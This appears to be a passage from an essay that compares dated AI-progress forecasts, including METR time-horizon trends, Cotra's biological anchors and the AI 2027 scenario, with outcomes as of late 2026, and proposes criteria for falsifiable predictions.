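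The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives a much worse impression. By August, only one of its five settled forecasts had come true. Three of the four failed forecasts came from company heads. Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Dario Amodei expected AI to write 90% of code, and Sam Altman expected agents to join the workforce.

The two records differ partly because they score forecasts differently. The ledger is deliberately limited to "the loudest public predictions", and it counts a forecast that comes true six months late as a miss, the same as one that never comes true. Todd measures how late each forecast was, which is more informative about the pace of progress. He isn't a neutral judge, since he argued in March 2025 that AI might match humans by 2030, though he also marks his own numbers as too slow. Together, the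 records suggest adding as much as a year to company leaders' dates rather than ignoring them.

### "It will level off soon"

A story about the end of exponential growth is just as easy to tell. Hartmann expected AI to reach its limits "quite soon" without giving a year. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes a list from Brooks of things we are "not on the verge of", including the end of coding as a job and the replacement of scientists by AI programs. People still do both jobs, but "on the verge" could mean one year or ten, which makes Brooks's claim hard to disprove. He has been much more careful on other subjects. According to Cognitive World's *Artificial Intelligence*, he attached dates to a set of predictions to slow down exaggerated expectations.

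A prediction that growth will level off "soon" also leaves open how far it will go first. If time horizons grow tenfold a year, they will reach ten times today's length if growth stops in one year and 1,000 times if it stops in three, and either could count as "soon". We can't work out when growth will stop by fitting a curve to past data because, as METR notes, tiny differences in the early part of an S-curve lead to "wildly different" ceilings.

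A forecast of a slowdown therefore needs a date and a mechanism, just as a forecast of continued growth does. The early-2026 post *METR Time Horizons* gave both. It predicted that reinforcement learning would run short of room to expand, and it included a trend line on which the doubling time returned to seven months by the end of 2026.

### Seven forecasts and their outcomes

The table compares seven dated forecasts with what had happened by late November 2026. The oldest is the "biological anchors" report, in which Cotra used estimates of the brain's computing power to predict when developers could afford to train AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do almost any mental task a person can. An episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026) calls the report the landmark forecast of the early 2020s.

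On time horizons, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, or roughly 40 hours.

| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biological anchors, 2020 | AGI around the 2050s | Most forecasts now range from the late 2020s to the 2040s | Probably too slow |
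| METR's seven-month trend, 2025 | Horizon just under 20 hours at the end of 2026 | About 40 hours | Too slow |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | 80% horizon of 4 hours at the end of 2025 | About 1 hour in February 2026 | Too fast |
| Cotra, January 2026 | Horizon of 24 hours at the end of 2026 | About 40 hours | Too slow |
| Cotra, March 2026 | Horizon of over 100 hours at the end of 2026 | About 40 hours | Too fast so far |
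| *METR Time Horizons*, early 2026 | Doubling time back to 7 months by the end of 2026 | 3.6 months | No slowdown yet |
| AI Futures Project's model, August 2026 | Under 4% chance that AI would be making progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November | About 1.7 times as fast | Too slow |

METR's forecast looks better in hindsight than it was. Kwa and colleagues calculated a doubling time of 104 days from 2024 models, which is very close to the latest figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days. But they warned at the time that extrapolating from so few models wouldn't be reliable. The 70-day figure from SWE-bench would have been far too fast, and we know which of the two was right only because we now have the latest figure.

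Cotra's two forecasts show how hard it is to correct an error by the right amount. In January, her 20th-to-80th-percentile range was about 15 to 40 hours. After METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, she raised her guess to over 100. The outcome, "about a working week", is at the top of her first range and less than half her second guess. The second guess could still turn out to be right, because METR has changed its tasks, the outcome is a rough figure, and the newest models may do better. But the 12-hour estimate was so uncertain that it gave only weak support for such a large revision.

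The biological anchors report was right that more computing power would keep producing more able models, which many of its critics denied. Its main error was in estimating algorithmic progress. The only study available, by Hernandez and Brown, found that efficiency doubled every 16 months, but later estimates for language models put the doubling time at about eight months. Over ten years, the faster rate gives 15 doublings instead of 7.5, which is about 180 times more effective compute. A single wrong growth rate can therefore move a forecast date by decades even if the rest of the reasoning is sound.

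### Has *AI 2027* come true?

*AI 2027* has received the harshest criticism and some of the best marks for accuracy. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Bender called it "Big Tech fan fiction" and that Gary Marcus, another critic of the industry, called it fiction rather than science. But the same article says MIT Technology Review checked the scenario and found it largely correct on AI companies' revenue, electricity use, spending on data centres, and skill at coding and hacking. Its forecasts of social, economic and regulatory effects were badly wrong.

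In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July they raised the estimate to about 75%. The scenario came out in April 2025 and describes a takeoff that begins 21 months later, at the start of 2027, and ends after 33 months, at the end of that year. At 65% of the pace, those intervals become 32 and about 51 months, so the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from August 2027 to the end of 2028.

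The grade depends on how the predictions are combined. Grouping them by category gives between 58% and 66%, while the median of the individual predictions is 84%. An outsider's result is therefore useful. Johannes Haus, a consultant who broke the scenario into 66 testable hypotheses, had put progress at about 70% of the projected pace until late 2026.

In August 2025 the *AI 2027* scenario looked worse than this. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, and a reader of tdo's post called that strong evidence against the scenario's faster-than-exponential curve, which reached four hours by the end of the year. Greenblatt had also seen fairly good arguments that the 50% horizon might reach eight hours by then, but it was just over two. Progress did fall short of both expectations, so Todd's claim that almost everyone was too slow doesn't apply to them. But the inference that progress would stay slow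 held for only about six months.

Then METR reported on Anthropic, and Lifland and colleagues calculated that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. This success is partly luck, because the scenario contained two errors in opposite directions. The models' measured abilities rose more slowly than predicted, but AI sped up research more at a given level of ability than predicted. Even if superhuman AI researchers do arrive in 2027, as in the scenario, part of the reasoning behind that date will have been wrong.

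It is uncertain whether the AI Futures Project's August model missed, because the outcome is itself an estimate. METR's plausible range for the whole speedup is 1.3 to 3 times, which puts AI's contribution between about 1.2 and 2.4 times. A true figure of 1.2 would be consistent with the model. If the estimate of 1.7 is right, though, it would be strong evidence against the model. A rival model that had given the same outcome a 40% chance would become at least ten times as credible, relative to the August model, as it was before.

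The forecast of a return to seven-month doublings still had a month left, and METR's average could hide a recent slowdown. Ge, Bastani and Bastani predicted a plateau. The simpler version of their prediction has already failed, and the plateau in the other version hasn't appeared.

### What would count as support?

Most of these problems disappear if a claim states its measure, its period, its mechanism and the result that would refute it. For example, someone might predict that the best public model's 50% horizon on METR's current tasks will rise from about 40 hours in November 2026 to at least 200 hours in November 2027, because developers will keep adding computing power and training models on new kinds of checkable work. The horizon would have to double roughly every five months. A horizon below 200 hours in November 2027 would refute the prediction.

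Someone who expects a slowdown could reply that the horizon will stay below 80 hours, because the easy gains from reinforcement learning have run out. At most one of these claims can be true, and a result of 120 hours would refute both.

The claims must also allow for measurement error. The upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 times the lower end, while 200 hours is only 2.5 times 80, so testing one model that imprecisely couldn't show which claim was right. The two sides would have to agree beforehand on how many models to use or how narrow the interval has to be. Otherwise, either side could dismiss an unwelcome result as noise.

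If a forecast states its mechanism, readers can tell when it was right by luck. Suppose the horizon reached 400 hours in a year when computing power barely grew. The forecast of at least 200 would be correct, but its explanation would be wrong, and nobody should rely on it for the following year. A forecast can also have a sound explanation and the wrong numbers. In March 2025, Todd named four causes of progress that he expected to last through 2028: initial training, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning, and better software for running agents. All four have lasted so far, but his numbers for the end of 2026 were too low, so he can keep the explanation and correct the rates.
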